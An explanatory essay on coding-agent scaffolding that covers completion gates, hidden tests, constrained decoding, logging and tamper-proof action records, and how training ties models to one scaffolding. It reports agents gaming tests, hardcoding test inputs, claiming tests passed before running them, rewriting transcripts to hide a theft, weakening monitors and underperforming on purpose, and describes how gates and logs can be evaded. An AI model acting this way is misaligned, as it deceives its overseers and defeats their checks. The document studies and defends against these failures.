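A gate can protect the tests from the agent. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a gate that ignores the agent's claim to have finished and rescans the workspace after every turn for changes to the checking code. The gate also treats a new or altered test configuration file as tampering, because such a file can change which tests run without changing the tests themselves. In trials, no worker built to cheat got the gate to accept unfinished work.

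Counting the tests is another safeguard. In a scripted trial in *Assay* (2026), an agent broke some code, replaced the test that would have caught the fault with a placeholder, and ran a test command that really did pass. A careless reviewer accepted the change, but the gate rejected it because fewer tests had run than before and no person had approved the removal. Both trials used attacks that the designers had thought of, so they show that the safeguards work as intended, but not how often an agent would get round them.

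A reasonable rule lets the agent add tests freely but requires a person's approval to change or delete one. Freezing every test would be too strict, since agents have to add tests and some old tests are wrong. The rule would probably suit how agents already work, because Milanese and colleagues found that agents add tests relatively often and delete them relatively rarely.

An agent can still special-case tests that it can read but not edit. Hidden tests address this by checking inputs the agent hasn't seen. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the hidden tests combined features that the specification already required. For a database, a visible test might check sorting or grouping, while a hidden test would need both in the same query.

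Almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but agents often scored far lower on the hidden ones. For Claude Code the difference was 43 to 48 percentage points. The worst gaps grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code, although code size was only a rough predictor (R² = 0.21). More attempts didn't reliably close the gap.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which overstates what they measured. Some of it was clearly deliberate, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table. But an agent that builds two features correctly and fails to make them work together may just have written a bug. The gap matters either way to a developer deciding whether to accept the work.

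Hidden tests stop being a reliable check if the gate returns each failure to the agent, because the agent can then adjust its code to those tests as well. It is safer to run them once, after the visible tests pass, and send any failure to a person. The drawback is that the agent can't learn from them, which is probably why hiding all the tests lowered honest performance in ImpossibleBench.

A gate also needs to give the agent a legitimate way to stop without passing. Otherwise, an agent that correctly finds a test to be wrong can only keep failing or try to cheat the test. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, a hook that uses a model as judge can mark its condition as impossible, and the agent may then stop. For a gate written in plain code, the builder can let the agent finish with the status "needs a person", as long as the scaffolding never records that as a pass.

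### When to run the formatter

A source formatter such as Prettier lays out code by fixed rules. This takes no judgement, so there is little reason to have a model do it. The builder still has to decide when the formatter runs.

Running the formatter after every edit keeps the file tidy, but Claude Code shows nothing in the conversation when a formatting hook succeeds, so the model has no record of the change. Suppose the model writes a line with single quotation marks and Prettier changes them to double ones. Claude Code's editing tool finds the passage to replace by matching its exact text, so if the model later quotes its own version of the line, the edit fails and the model has to read the file again. If a file takes 4,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) and the model rereads it after each of ten edits, that adds 40,000 tokens to the conversation.

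Running the formatter once, when the agent tries to finish, avoids this and is the better choice for the date bug. The formatter should run before the tests, so that they check the exact text the developer will receive. It should change only the files the agent changed, or the developer will have to review layout changes all over the repository.

An early warning about broken syntax is more useful to an agent than an early correction of spacing, because the agent may build further work on a broken file. SWE-agent, an early coding agent released in 2024, had an editor that ran a linter on every edit and rejected edits that introduced syntax errors. Running on GPT-4 Turbo, the agent solved 18.0% of 300 tasks with the linter and 15.0% without it. That nine-task difference could be chance, and current models make fewer syntax errors, but an early warning is still useful when they make one.

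### Forcing the form of a reply

Code can also control the format of the model's own output. A model that requests a tool has to name it and supply its inputs in a form that software can read, usually JSON. The builder can describe the form in the prompt and hope for the best, or use constrained decoding, which makes an invalid reply impossible. It works like this:

1. The builder supplies a schema, which is a formal description of the permitted output. For a test report, it might require a field called `status` whose value is either `pass` or `fail`.
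2. Software converts the schema into a set of states, each of which determines what may come next.
3. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.
4. The software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1.
5. The software picks a token from those that remain, moves to the next state and repeats the process until the output is complete.

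In symbols, if the model gives token t the probability p(t) and A is the set of permitted tokens, then the new probability of each permitted token is

p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u), where the sum runs over every token u in A.

Suppose the model gives `pass` a probability of 0.30, `fail` 0.10, and all other tokens together 0.60. After the software removes the other tokens, `pass` has a probability of 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75 and `fail` has 0.25.

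The result will fit the schema unless the reply is cut off at its length limit, but it may still be false. If the tests never ran, the model can't give a truthful answer under this schema. Adding `not_run` as a third value would fix that, but it would be better still for the scaffolding to fill in this field from its own record.

Researchers disagree about whether constrained decoding harms reasoning. Tam and colleagues reported in 2024 that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in a fixed format, and generally worse still when the format was stricter. One cause was that GPT-3.5, in some of the tests, gave its answer before its reasoning. Later that year dottxt, a company that makes software for constrained decoding, repeated some of the tests with a different model and better-matched prompts, and found slightly higher scores with constraints than without.

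A 2025 method called CRANE helps explain the conflict. It lets the model reason in free text and constrains only the final answer. On tests of symbolic reasoning, this raised accuracy by up to 10 percentage points over both fully constrained and unconstrained generation. The harm seems to come mainly from schemas that leave no room to reason, so an agent's builder can avoid it by letting the model reason first and constraining only the tool request.

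### Log statements in the agent's code

"Logging" can mean two things in an agent system. A program's log statements record what it does when it runs, such as failing to read a date. The scaffolding can also record what the agent did while writing the program.

Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, studied log statements in 4,550 agent-written pull requests from 81 repositories. In 58.4% of the repositories with any logging changes, agents changed logging in a smaller share of their pull requests than people did. They also reported that agents failed to comply with 67% of requests about logging, and that people made 72.5% of the later repairs to logging in agents' pull requests. They concluded that written instructions are not enough and recommended deterministic guardrails, such as linters that block code without adequate logging.

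The 67% failure rate rests on very little data. It matches the result for requests in linked issues (descriptions of a task), where agents complied with only 5 of 15, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 85%. For another 36 pull requests, instruction files included requests for new log statements. Agents complied in only three, but the scaffolding may not have shown them the file. The agents also ran on older models, from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

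For comparison with the 72.5%, people made 99.5% of the later logging changes in pull requests written by people. People or bots later revised the logging in 77.2% of agents' pull requests that changed logging, compared with 81.6% of people's. Ouatiti and colleagues counted every later change to a log statement, whether or not it corrected a mistake. So people still look after the logging in agents' code, but the figures don't show that agents create extra repair work.

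Even if agents do ignore logging requests, guardrails would solve only part of the problem. Code can check that a program uses the project's own logging library, that no temporary debugging output remains, or that every error-handling block contains a log statement. It can't check whether the message would help somebody diagnose a fault. An agent could pass the last check by logging only the word "error", much as it can pass a faulty test by adding a special case.

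Requiring more logging could also make the logs worse. Ouatiti and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which a model wrote redundant log statements in most cases. In their own data, agents matched people fairly well on error messages but differed more on informational messages and on logging inside loops, where the right amount depends on how people will use the log. The study didn't test guardrails, so it doesn't show whether they would help.

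A linter can require the date function to use the project's logger. The model has to decide whether to log every date the function can't read, which might flood the log, and whether those dates could be people's birthdays. A reviewer should check both decisions.

### A record the agent can't change

Recording the agent's own actions requires no such judgement. The scaffolding already handles every tool call, so it can save each one with its result. The most important choice is where to store the record.

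The logging hook shown earlier wrote to `agent-log.txt` inside the repository, so an agent that can edit the repository can also edit the log. An agent that can run shell commands on the developer's machine without a sandbox can also edit the fuller transcript that Claude Code saves there. Logs that the agent can edit are useful for debugging, but they're weak evidence in a dispute about what the agent did.

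Ghosh scripted an agent to read a secret password, send it out and then rewrite its own transcript to hide the theft. A simple keyword check found nothing wrong in the altered transcript but found the theft in a copy the agent couldn't reach. Ghosh's system also signs each tool call with a secret key that stays on the host machine, outside the agent's sandbox. If anyone later changes or removes an entry, the signatures no longer match. This protection depends on keeping the key safe, and Ghosh is reporting on a tool he built himself.

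He then gave Sonnet 5.5 the same opportunity in 40 runs, and it never touched its transcript. With no cases in 40, the true rate could still be as high as 8.8%. Sonnet also never looked at the folder, so the runs don't show that it would leave the transcript alone if it noticed the opportunity. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the systems meant to monitor them.

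An outside record is also useful when nobody is trying to hide anything. In three of Ghosh's runs, Sonnet edited a test so that it would pass, ran the tests and then restored the original, leaving no trace in the final files. In five others, it had not yet run the tests when it wrote a report saying that they passed. It corrected the report after they failed, and only the record of tool calls preserved the first version.

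Code should make the record, and a model or a person should read it, because fixed rules can miss gaming that the record reveals. Ghosh's fixed rules caught 27 of the 55 gamed solutions, while a model that read the record caught all 55. Models do less well on larger tasks. In ImpossibleBench, two Claude models acting as monitors caught 86–89% of the gaming on single-function puzzles, but only 42–65% on tasks from real repositories.

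In Claude Code, a developer can store the log where the agent can't change it, and this takes little extra work. A hook can send the details of each event to a server through a web address. If the agent has no account on that server, it can't alter entries that have already arrived. It might still stop new ones by changing the settings, so the hook belongs in an administrator's managed settings. Another kind of hook can record or block changes to the settings files during a session.

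Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. An ordinary coding agent would not usually count as high-risk. Article 19 requires providers of high-risk systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Neither article requires the logs to be tamper-proof. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

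### How Stripe divides the work

The payments company Stripe uses coding agents that work without supervision until a pull request is ready. Each run follows a fixed plan, which Stripe's *Minions* calls a blueprint. Some steps in a blueprint run ordinary code, and others start an agent loop with a limited task.

| Step | Who does it |
| :- | :- |
| Prepare an isolated machine with the code loaded | Code |
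| Fetch material from links in the request | Code |
| Implement the task | Agent |
| Run selected linters, and repeat until the result is ready to push | Code, with the agent fixing what code can't |
| Push the changes to the shared test system | Code |
| Run the relevant tests, out of more than three million | Code |
| Apply known automatic fixes for failed tests | Code |
| Repair any remaining failures | Agent, once |
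| Push again and run the tests a second time | Code |
| Review the result | Person |

The agent doesn't decide whether the linters run. It still has plenty of freedom within its own steps, and it can work without asking permission because its machine has no access to customer data or live services.

Stripe allows at most two rounds of the full tests, because each round takes time and computing power and the company expects diminishing returns from more. If the tests still fail after the second round, the work goes to an engineer. This rule also lets the agent fail openly and limits how long it can spend adjusting its code to fit the tests.

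Stripe merges more than 1,300 of these pull requests each week. People review them but write none of the code. The division therefore works well enough for daily use in a very large codebase, but it's unclear how much the blueprint contributes, because Stripe has published no comparison with the same agent working freely. The company says running predictable steps in code saves tokens and makes the system more reliable, but it gives no figures for either. The weekly total also doesn't include the runs engineers abandoned or measure how often the merged code turned out to be faulty.

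### The date bug, step by step

The same approach gives a complete division of work for the repository with the date bug:

| Step | Who does it | What happens |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 1. Save a baseline | Code | Copies the existing tests and `package.json` to a place the agent can't change, and counts the tests. |
| 2. Understand the request | Model | Reads the function and the documentation. Asks the developer if it's still unclear whether the day comes first. |
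| 3. Write a test | Model | Adds a test that expects 03/04/2026 to give 3 April. |
| 4. Check the new test | Code | Runs the test on the old function and confirms that it fails. |
| 5. Repair the function | Model | Chooses how to fix the bug and what the function should log. |
| 6. Format and lint | Code | Runs Prettier and the linter on the changed files when the model tries to finish. |
| 7. Run the tests | Code | Runs the saved tests and the new one, and records the exit code, the number of tests and the version of the files. |
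| 8. Interpret any failure | Model | Decides whether the fault is in the function, the test or the set-up, and gets one more attempt. |
| 9. Run hidden tests | Code | Tries other dates once and sends any failure to the developer. |
| 10. Report | Code and model | Code inserts the recorded test result. The model explains the change and mentions any special cases. |
| 11. Approve | Person | Reviews the change and any request to alter an old test. |

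Throughout the run, the scaffolding also sends every tool call and its result to a log on another machine.

Step 4 requires the new test to fail before the repair and pass after it, which blocks the kind of useless repair that got through the simple test gate. The test could still fail for the wrong reason, such as a misspelt function name, so the developer should read it.

Not every project needs all eleven steps. Hidden tests for a single date function may take more work to write than they save, while formatting and an ordinary test run take almost none once the developer has set them up.

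If an old test expects 4 March, the correct repair will make that test fail in step 7. The model can't edit the saved copy of the test, and it shouldn't add a special case just to make the test pass. In step 8 it can stop and report that the test contradicts the request. The scaffolding records the run as "needs a person", and the developer decides which date is right.

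## Do models come to depend on their scaffolding?

A model can pick up habits in training that suit one scaffolding and fail in another. During a task, an agent might take less care because it expects a check to catch its mistakes. A development team can also keep relying on checks it wrote for an older model after newer models no longer make the mistakes those checks were meant to prevent. Researchers have measured the training habits several times, but there is much less evidence for the other two kinds of dependence.

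### Moving a model to unfamiliar scaffolding

Developers often improve a model's coding by fine-tuning it, or training it further, on examples of the work. Most open collections of these examples come from one program, OpenHands. Training on them exposes a model to OpenHands' tools, message formats and order of work thousands of times, and may never expose it to another program's.

*DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested how such models perform with other scaffoldings. It compared four fine-tuned models with the two general models they were built from, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports. The tests used four scaffoldings, ranging from Claude Code to mini-swe-agent, a program of about 100 lines that gives the model only a command line. The table shows the percentage of bugs fixed, with the change from the original model in brackets.

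| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Qwen3-32B (original) | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 (+23.6) | 44.2 (+21.0) | 8.4 (−10.0) | 37.6 (+29.6) |
| SERA | 54.2 (+25.2) | 33.4 (+10.2) | 35.8 (+17.4) | 26.4 (+18.4) |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 (+21.5) | 50.8 (+27.6) | 26.2 (+7.8) | 15.6 (+7.6) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (original) | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
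| Nebius | 49.7 (+24.5) | 46.0 (+19.2) | 35.8 (+8.2) | 20.4 (+6.4) |

The SWE-Lego and Nebius models were both trained on OpenHands runs, and both scored lower in other scaffolds. The Nebius model scored 49.7% in OpenHands and 20.4% in mini-swe-agent, while SWE-Lego scored 52.6% in OpenHands and 8.4% in OpenCode.

SWE-Lego collapsed because it writes its tool calls in a format that OpenCode can't parse. In most runs, OpenCode found no action to carry out. SERA and Nex-N1 had a similar problem in Claude Code, where every request failed at first because the models' token limit conflicted with a limit fixed in the program. The table gives their scores after the researchers worked around this. Such failures are weak evidence of how well a model can fix bugs, and an engineer can often repair them with code that translates between the model's format and the program's.

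Thangarajah and colleagues argue that fine-tuning causes the wider gap, because the original models' scores vary less across the four programs. They do vary less in percentage points, with 21 points between Qwen3-32B's best and worst scores and 28 to 44 points between the fine-tuned models'. But Qwen3-32B's best score was much lower, so its fall from 29.0% to 8.0% is a loss of 72% of that score. Of the three models built from it, SERA and Nex-N1 lost smaller shares (51% and 69%) and SWE-Lego lost a larger one (84%). In the other family, the original model lost 49% and Nebius, the fine-tuned one, lost 59%.

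Percentage points can mislead here because a model with a higher success rate can drop by more points. Suppose new scaffolding makes half of all otherwise successful runs fail. A model that fixes 50% of bugs then loses 25 points and one that fixes 24% loses 12, although neither has come to depend on its old scaffolding.

The changes in brackets also make the fine-tuned models look less dependent on their scaffolding. The fine-tuned models beat their original models in 15 of 16 comparisons, and the exception is the parsing failure. SWE-Lego gained more in mini-swe-agent than in OpenHands. The researchers took the fine-tuned models' OpenHands scores from published reports but ran the other tests themselves, so differences in set-up may account for some of the gap.

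A second experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that training creates habits. The researchers ran GLM-4.7 in Claude Code and kept 576 runs that fixed the bug. They then trained another model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, on those runs and tested it before and after.

| | Before training | After training | Gain relative to the earlier score |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code (used in training) | 42.8% | 52.8% | 23% |
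| OpenCode | 46.0% | 47.6% | 3% |
| mini-swe-agent | 35.4% | 39.2% | 11% |

The model did best in OpenCode before training and best in Claude Code afterwards. It improved most in the scaffold it was trained in, whether the gain is measured in points or as a proportion. The same team ran every test. The gains in other scaffolds are small enough to be due to chance.

It's less clear what the model learned. Thangarajah and colleagues think it mainly learned a habit of planning, which includes how it divides the work into steps and when it stops exploring and starts editing. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the plan, the untrained Qwen3-Coder-30B improved from 42.8% to 57.8% in Claude Code. But the planner could first explore the repository for up to 500 turns, so the plan also contained a stronger model's findings about the code. Training on the planning steps alone worked as well as training on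 whole runs (53.8% against 52.8%), but no model was trained on the other steps alone. The programs also differ in their tool formats and in how they handle long conversations, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't separate the effects of these differences from those of planning.

### Copying runs and practising tasks

The training above was supervised, meaning the model learned to reproduce recorded runs token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself, and training makes the behaviour in its better-scoring attempts more likely. A model that copies runs also copies their format, so one might expect it to adapt less well to a different one.

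In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models both ways to build machine-learning systems for data competitions. The table shows how often each model produced a valid entry across 62 tasks, in two scaffoldings absent from the reinforcement training.

| Model and scaffolding | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement |
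| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Qwen3-14B in MLE-Agent | 27.4% | 3.2% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3-14B in AIDE | 74.2% | 62.9% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-30B in MLE-Agent | 71.0% | 17.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-30B in AIDE | 59.7% | 66.1% | 77.4% |

In MLE-Agent, the supervised 30B model produced 11 valid entries, while the original produced 44. In AIDE, the supervised model did slightly better than the original, so supervised training does not always make a model brittle.

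The two groups of models also trained on different tasks. The supervised models learned from Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs on 60 tasks, while the reinforcement models practised on 848 synthetic tasks derived from those 60. The larger and more varied set of tasks may explain some of the difference. Still, the reinforcement models practised in only one loop and beat the originals in all four rows, so training in a single scaffolding doesn't have to make a model depend on it.

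Varied training is another possible remedy. DeepSeek trained the model described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) with many different tools, environments and message formats, then tested it in eight configurations of six programs. Scores ranged from 65.5% to 74.2% on one coding benchmark and from 84.1% to 90.6% on another. The worst configuration was 12% below the best on the first benchmark and 7% below it on the second. Both gaps are far smaller than any loss in the DCAS table. Five of the six models in that table had their lowest score in mini-swe-agent, where DeepSeek's model had its highest score on the first benchmark.

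DeepSeek calls this result consistent with its varied training data, but it didn't train a second version on narrower data. The model is also far larger than those in the DCAS study. Nex-N1 is a partial counterexample, since it also learned from several formats and still dropped to 15.6% in mini-swe-agent. Variety may help, but nobody has yet shown how much a model needs.

### Help that disappears after training

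Scaffolding can also give a model temporary help while it learns. In the experiments below, the training software adds written advice to the prompt, such as a procedure for finding and cleaning an object in a simulated house. The developer hopes the model will eventually do the task without the advice.

Help is useful because a common form of reinforcement learning, called GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its score for training is

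Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε),

where ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. When every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens when every attempt succeeds. If each of n attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

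1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With eight attempts per group, about 34% of groups are mixed at a 5% success rate, and more than 99% are mixed at a 50% success rate. Advice that raises the success rate from 5% to 50% therefore gives the model much more to learn from. Advice that makes success certain gives it nothing to learn from, because no groups are mixed.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PATS*, adjust the advice to the model's progress:

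1. Training starts with no advice. The model makes eight attempts at each task.
2. Software compares the successes with the failures and tracks a running success rate for each type of task.
3. If the rate is low, a second model adds advice. If it is moderate, the second model revises the advice to address the failures that remain. If it is high, the second model removes what is no longer needed.
4. The next round of attempts uses the new advice.
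5. When training ends, the developer discards all of it.

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScaffold*, decide separately for each task whether to give any advice. The model makes four attempts alone, then writes four pieces of advice based on them. The software scores each piece without running the task again. Let d be the change in the average log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens of a recorded attempt when the advice is in the prompt. If some attempts succeeded and others failed, the score is

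U = ½ (average d over successes) − ½ (average d over failures).

Good advice makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less probable. If the highest-scoring advice has a positive U, the model makes four more attempts with that advice. Otherwise, it makes four more without advice. It trains on all eight attempts, so at least half of its practice is unaided.

Both teams compared their method with methods that normally keep the advice after training. The table shows success rates with the advice and after it was removed. ALFWorld is a set of simulated household tasks, and WebShop is a simulated online shop. The two papers used different test sets and models, so only figures in the same row are directly comparable.

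| Method and model size | Task | With advice | Without advice |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| PATS, 1.5 billion parameters | ALFWorld | 79.1% | 80.7% |
| PATS, 7 billion | ALFWorld | 90.0% | 89.3% |
| SkillRL, 1.5 billion | ALFWorld | 71.9% | 47.4% |
| SkillRL, 7 billion | ALFWorld | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Evolving-RL, 8 billion | WebShop | 41.8% | 27.7% |
| Evolving-RL, 8 billion | ALFWorld | 74.8% | 77.0% |
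| SkillScaffold, 8 billion | WebShop | Not reported | 45.1% |
| SkillScaffold, 8 billion | ALFWorld | Not reported | 94.8% |

The small SkillRL model came to depend heavily on the advice it received. Without that advice it scored 47.4%, compared with 67.9% for a model trained by ordinary GRPO that had never received any. The larger SkillRL model lost much less when the advice was removed. Evolving-RL depended on its advice in the shop but not in the house, so a developer can't infer dependence from the training method alone.

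The model trained with PATS performed almost as well after the advice was removed. That alone doesn't prove that the model absorbed the advice, since removing useless advice wouldn't hurt performance either. Shi and colleagues therefore trained a version from the same starting point without the advice, and it scored 73.6%, about seven points below the full method. Zhong, Wang and colleagues ran a similar control, in which the model still learned to write advice but never used it in its attempts. It scored 90.3% in ALFWorld and 41.5% in WebShop, about four points below the full method in each.

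Zhong, Wang and colleagues also tested the model later, without advice, on tasks it had needed advice to solve early in training. Its success rate rose by 29.6 percentage points in ALFWorld and 16.6 in simulated customer service. These figures probably exaggerate how much the model absorbed from the advice, because it had also kept practising and the test used tasks from its own training.

These experiments all tested advice. None of them trained a model behind a gate and then removed the gate, which could give a quite different result. Suppose training rewards only the final state of an airline's database. An agent that attempts a forbidden cancellation, gets blocked and then finishes correctly earns the same reward as one that never made the attempt. Training would then do nothing to discourage the attempt, and the agent could make it again once the gate was gone. A developer who trains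 a model behind gates should therefore count blocked attempts, penalise them if they matter, and test the finished model without the gates in a safe environment.

### Does a later check make an agent careless?

Economists use the term moral hazard for the tendency to take more risk when somebody else bears the consequences. Safety engineers have a related idea, risk compensation, that drivers with seatbelts or better brakes drive less carefully and lose some of the benefit. An agent told that a completion gate will run the tests might similarly do less to get the code right.

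In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) apply the argument to the people who build agents. They consider systems that can automatically undo an agent's mistakes, for example by releasing money held for a booking. Because confirmation requests annoy users, a developer who knows that mistakes are easy to undo may let the agent guess more often. The developer gets a smoother product, but other people bear the consequences of failed attempts and of any mistake that can't be undone. Bhatia and Neuman suggest keeping a permanent record of each reversal and counting it against the agent that caused it. They present the effect as a hypothesis that nobody has measured in such systems, and note that researchers still dispute it even for road safety.

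The most relevant experiment on whether models behave this way is in Malenfant (2026), *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Two agents each have to choose from a list of options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which option is unsafe, and it gives up points and the chance of an easy reward to do so. It can then post a warning.

Models generally checked less often as the point deduction for checking increased. GPT-5.6 Sol checked in 98.9% of cases when checking deducted 0.15 points and in 4.4% when it deducted 0.40. Claude Opus 4.8 always checked when there was no deduction, but checked in only 13.3% of cases at 0.40. Claude Fable 5 checked in 55.6% of cases with no deduction and in none at 0.40.

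In a second version, Malenfant fixed the partner's behaviour so that the team succeeded only if the model checked. Let α be the model's share of the team's reward and k the cost of checking. With the other rewards in the game, checking benefits the model itself when

α > 0.35 + k.

GPT-5.6 Sol switched from not checking to checking almost exactly at this point. Fable 5, by contrast, checked in 97.9% of the cases where doing so would lower its own reward, although it had understood the payoffs. In its explanations, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the other agent safe. It had largely stopped checking in the first version, so its willingness to check depends on the set-up.

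The formula suggests that a later check might weaken the model's incentive to do its own. Suppose that α is 0.50 and k is 0.10, so that checking earns the model 0.50 points and deducts 0.45. If a later check would rescue the team 20% of the time anyway, the benefit of the model's own check falls to 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.40 points. This is less than the 0.45 points deducted, so a model that only maximised its own reward would stop checking. But this is an extrapolation, because Malenfant's game had no later check. Coding agents also rarely receive an explicit penalty for being careful.

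Other evidence points the other way. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, told seven open-weight models that they were being evaluated. The models then tended to falsify fewer records and use a forbidden tool less often, though the effects were weak. In a third task, they tended to do worse on questions about hazardous subjects, which the researchers counted as deliberate underperformance. In Ghosh's experiment, Sonnet 5.5 also gamed far fewer impossible tests when its instructions mentioned the session was recorded.

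These notices tell a model that somebody may observe its behaviour. A completion gate can also catch the model's errors and give it another try. Expecting to be observed could make an agent more careful, even if expecting to be corrected makes it less careful. A message such as "the tests will run when you finish" creates both expectations.

None of these studies directly tests whether an agent takes less care when it knows a check will follow. A direct test would be fairly simple. An experimenter could run the same completion gate on every task, tell the agent about it in only half of the runs, and compare the work when each agent first tries to finish, before the uninformed agents can discover the gate. If the informed agents left more faults or ran fewer tests of their own, then knowing about the gate made them less careful.

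Such a test should count faults that the gate can't catch separately from those it can. If a gate catches 90% of the faults it looks for, only half as many as before would get through even if agents made five times as many because of it. In general, a gate that catches a share r of these faults reduces the number that get through as long as agents make fewer than 1/(1 − r) times as many.

A fault outside the gate's coverage gets no such reduction. In the repository with the date bug, an agent might leave all testing to a gate whose tests include no day-first dates. If the agent would otherwise have tried such a date itself, the gate has made the result worse. An agent that leaves only the covered cases to the gate loses nothing and saves some work.

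### Checks that outlive their purpose

Some parts of scaffolding make up for a model's weaknesses, such as a reminder to read an error message before trying again. Others enforce the project's requirements, such as a ban on deleting customer data. A better model can make the reminder unnecessary, but the ban is still required however good the model becomes.

Help that a model doesn't need can lower its success rate. Zhong, Wang and colleagues sorted tasks by how often a model solved them alone in four attempts. Advice raised success on tasks that the model usually failed. On tasks that it usually solved, advice lowered success on average, and even the best piece of advice made little or no difference. Overall, the model succeeded 61.8% of the time without advice, 63.0% when it always received the highest-scoring advice, and 67.6% when it received that advice only if the software predicted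 a benefit.

Those figures compare easy and hard tasks for a single model. But when a team switches to a better model, more of its tasks become easy, and advice written for the old model may start to hinder the new one. DeepSeek's results fit this pattern, since its own scaffolding scored higher in minimal mode than in standard mode on both benchmarks. The two modes differ in several ways, though, so the result doesn't show whether any particular part should be removed.

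Checks can also become outdated without any change in the model. The outdated instruction files in Xu and Wu's paper led agents to rewrite working code, and a gate that enforced the same outdated rule would cause such rewrites more reliably. A team that switches logging libraries has to update both the instruction file and the gate.

It's tempting to remove a check once it stops blocking anything, but the silence has several possible explanations:

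- The model no longer makes the mistake.
- The mistake is rare, and the check has simply not met one lately.
- The mistake still happens in a form that the check doesn't recognise.
- The check has stopped running.

The last of these is a risk after an update. Thangarajah and colleagues note that a newer version of Claude Code changed the definitions of its tools. A hook that looks for a tool by its old name will never fire, and its log will look the same as if the problem it checks for had disappeared. Deliberately breaking the rule in a safe environment shows whether the check still works.

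A short record kept with each check makes the check easier to review. It should give the failure that prompted the check, the model that caused the failure, the date and an example that should trigger the check. Without this record, a new team member can't easily tell whether an odd rule prevents a serious fault or works around a model that nobody uses any more.

### Switching off one check at a time

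A team can find out whether it still needs a check by removing it and measuring what happens. The method is the same as in an ordinary controlled experiment:

1. Choose one check and write down which failure it should prevent.
2. Collect tasks that resemble the agent's real work, and include some that tempt it into that failure.
3. Make a second version of the scaffolding in which the check records what it would have done but never acts or sends the agent a message.
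4. Keep the model, prompts, tools, time limits and all other checks the same.
5. Run both versions several times on every task, in a sandbox if the check prevents irreversible actions.
6. Compare the number of violations, the number of successes and the cost.

If the instruction file mentions the check, researchers who remove the check must also decide whether to remove that sentence. Leaving it in measures only the effect of the check's actions, while removing it measures the combined effect of the check and the sentence, including any effect on how careful the agent is.

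Counting violations is essential because success rates may not reflect them. Yu and colleagues' retail gate prevented most policy violations but barely changed the success rate, so a team that measured only success would have seen no reason to keep it.

The test usually needs more runs than a team expects. In a pilot study, SkillScaffold estimated the effect of a piece of advice on a task twice, using separate runs. With one run per estimate, the two estimates disagreed in 23% of cases about whether the advice helped or harmed. With eight runs each, they still disagreed in 16%. Averaging over many tasks gives a steadier estimate, but small effects are still hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 75%, a team needs about 1,100 independent runs of each version. If none of the 1,100 runs without the check contains a violation, the true violation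 rate could still be as high as 0.27%. That may be low enough to retire a formatting rule, but it is too high to retire a rule against leaking patient records.

Switching off one check at a time can give misleading results when checks overlap. If a hook and a completion gate both catch missing tests, switching off either one changes nothing because the other still works. A team that removes both on that evidence will bring the fault back. Reddy and colleagues' airline gates may have overlapped in this way. After testing checks one at a time, a team should also test the scaffolding with all the checks it plans to remove switched off together.

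Habits from training can also affect the result. If a model trained with a planning step does worse without it, the model may simply not be used to working that way. Keeping the step makes sense for that model, but the next model may not need it.

If the check turns out to be unnecessary, the team can leave the silent version running. It blocks nothing, takes little to run, and will show whether the old failure returns when the model, the tools or the work changes.

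## How much of a capability score belongs to the scaffolding?

A team can measure what one check contributes by switching it off, and researchers have measured the effect of whole scaffoldings by swapping one for another while keeping the models and tasks the same. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found a gap of 23.8 points between the best and worst of six scaffoldings. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a gap of 27.4 points among five scaffoldings on a single model. One of its scaffoldings scored 19.1% or 73.4%, depending on how the researchers connected it to the benchmark.

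By contrast, Liu and Han (2026) found in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that swapping the scaffolding usually changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same scaffolding.

### Where the large gaps come from

Yao and colleagues gave 106 programming, data and office tasks to every combination of six scaffoldings and eight models, once each. The scaffolding NanoBot scored 76.2 on average, and OpenClaw scored 52.4. Each score is the share of the task the agent completed multiplied by another model's rating of how well it worked. The rating explains little of the gap, because the completion scores alone were 81.6% and 60.0%. Chance also explains little of it, since each average covers 848 runs. But the gap is an average over eight models, so it doesn't show how much the scaffolding matters for any one of them.

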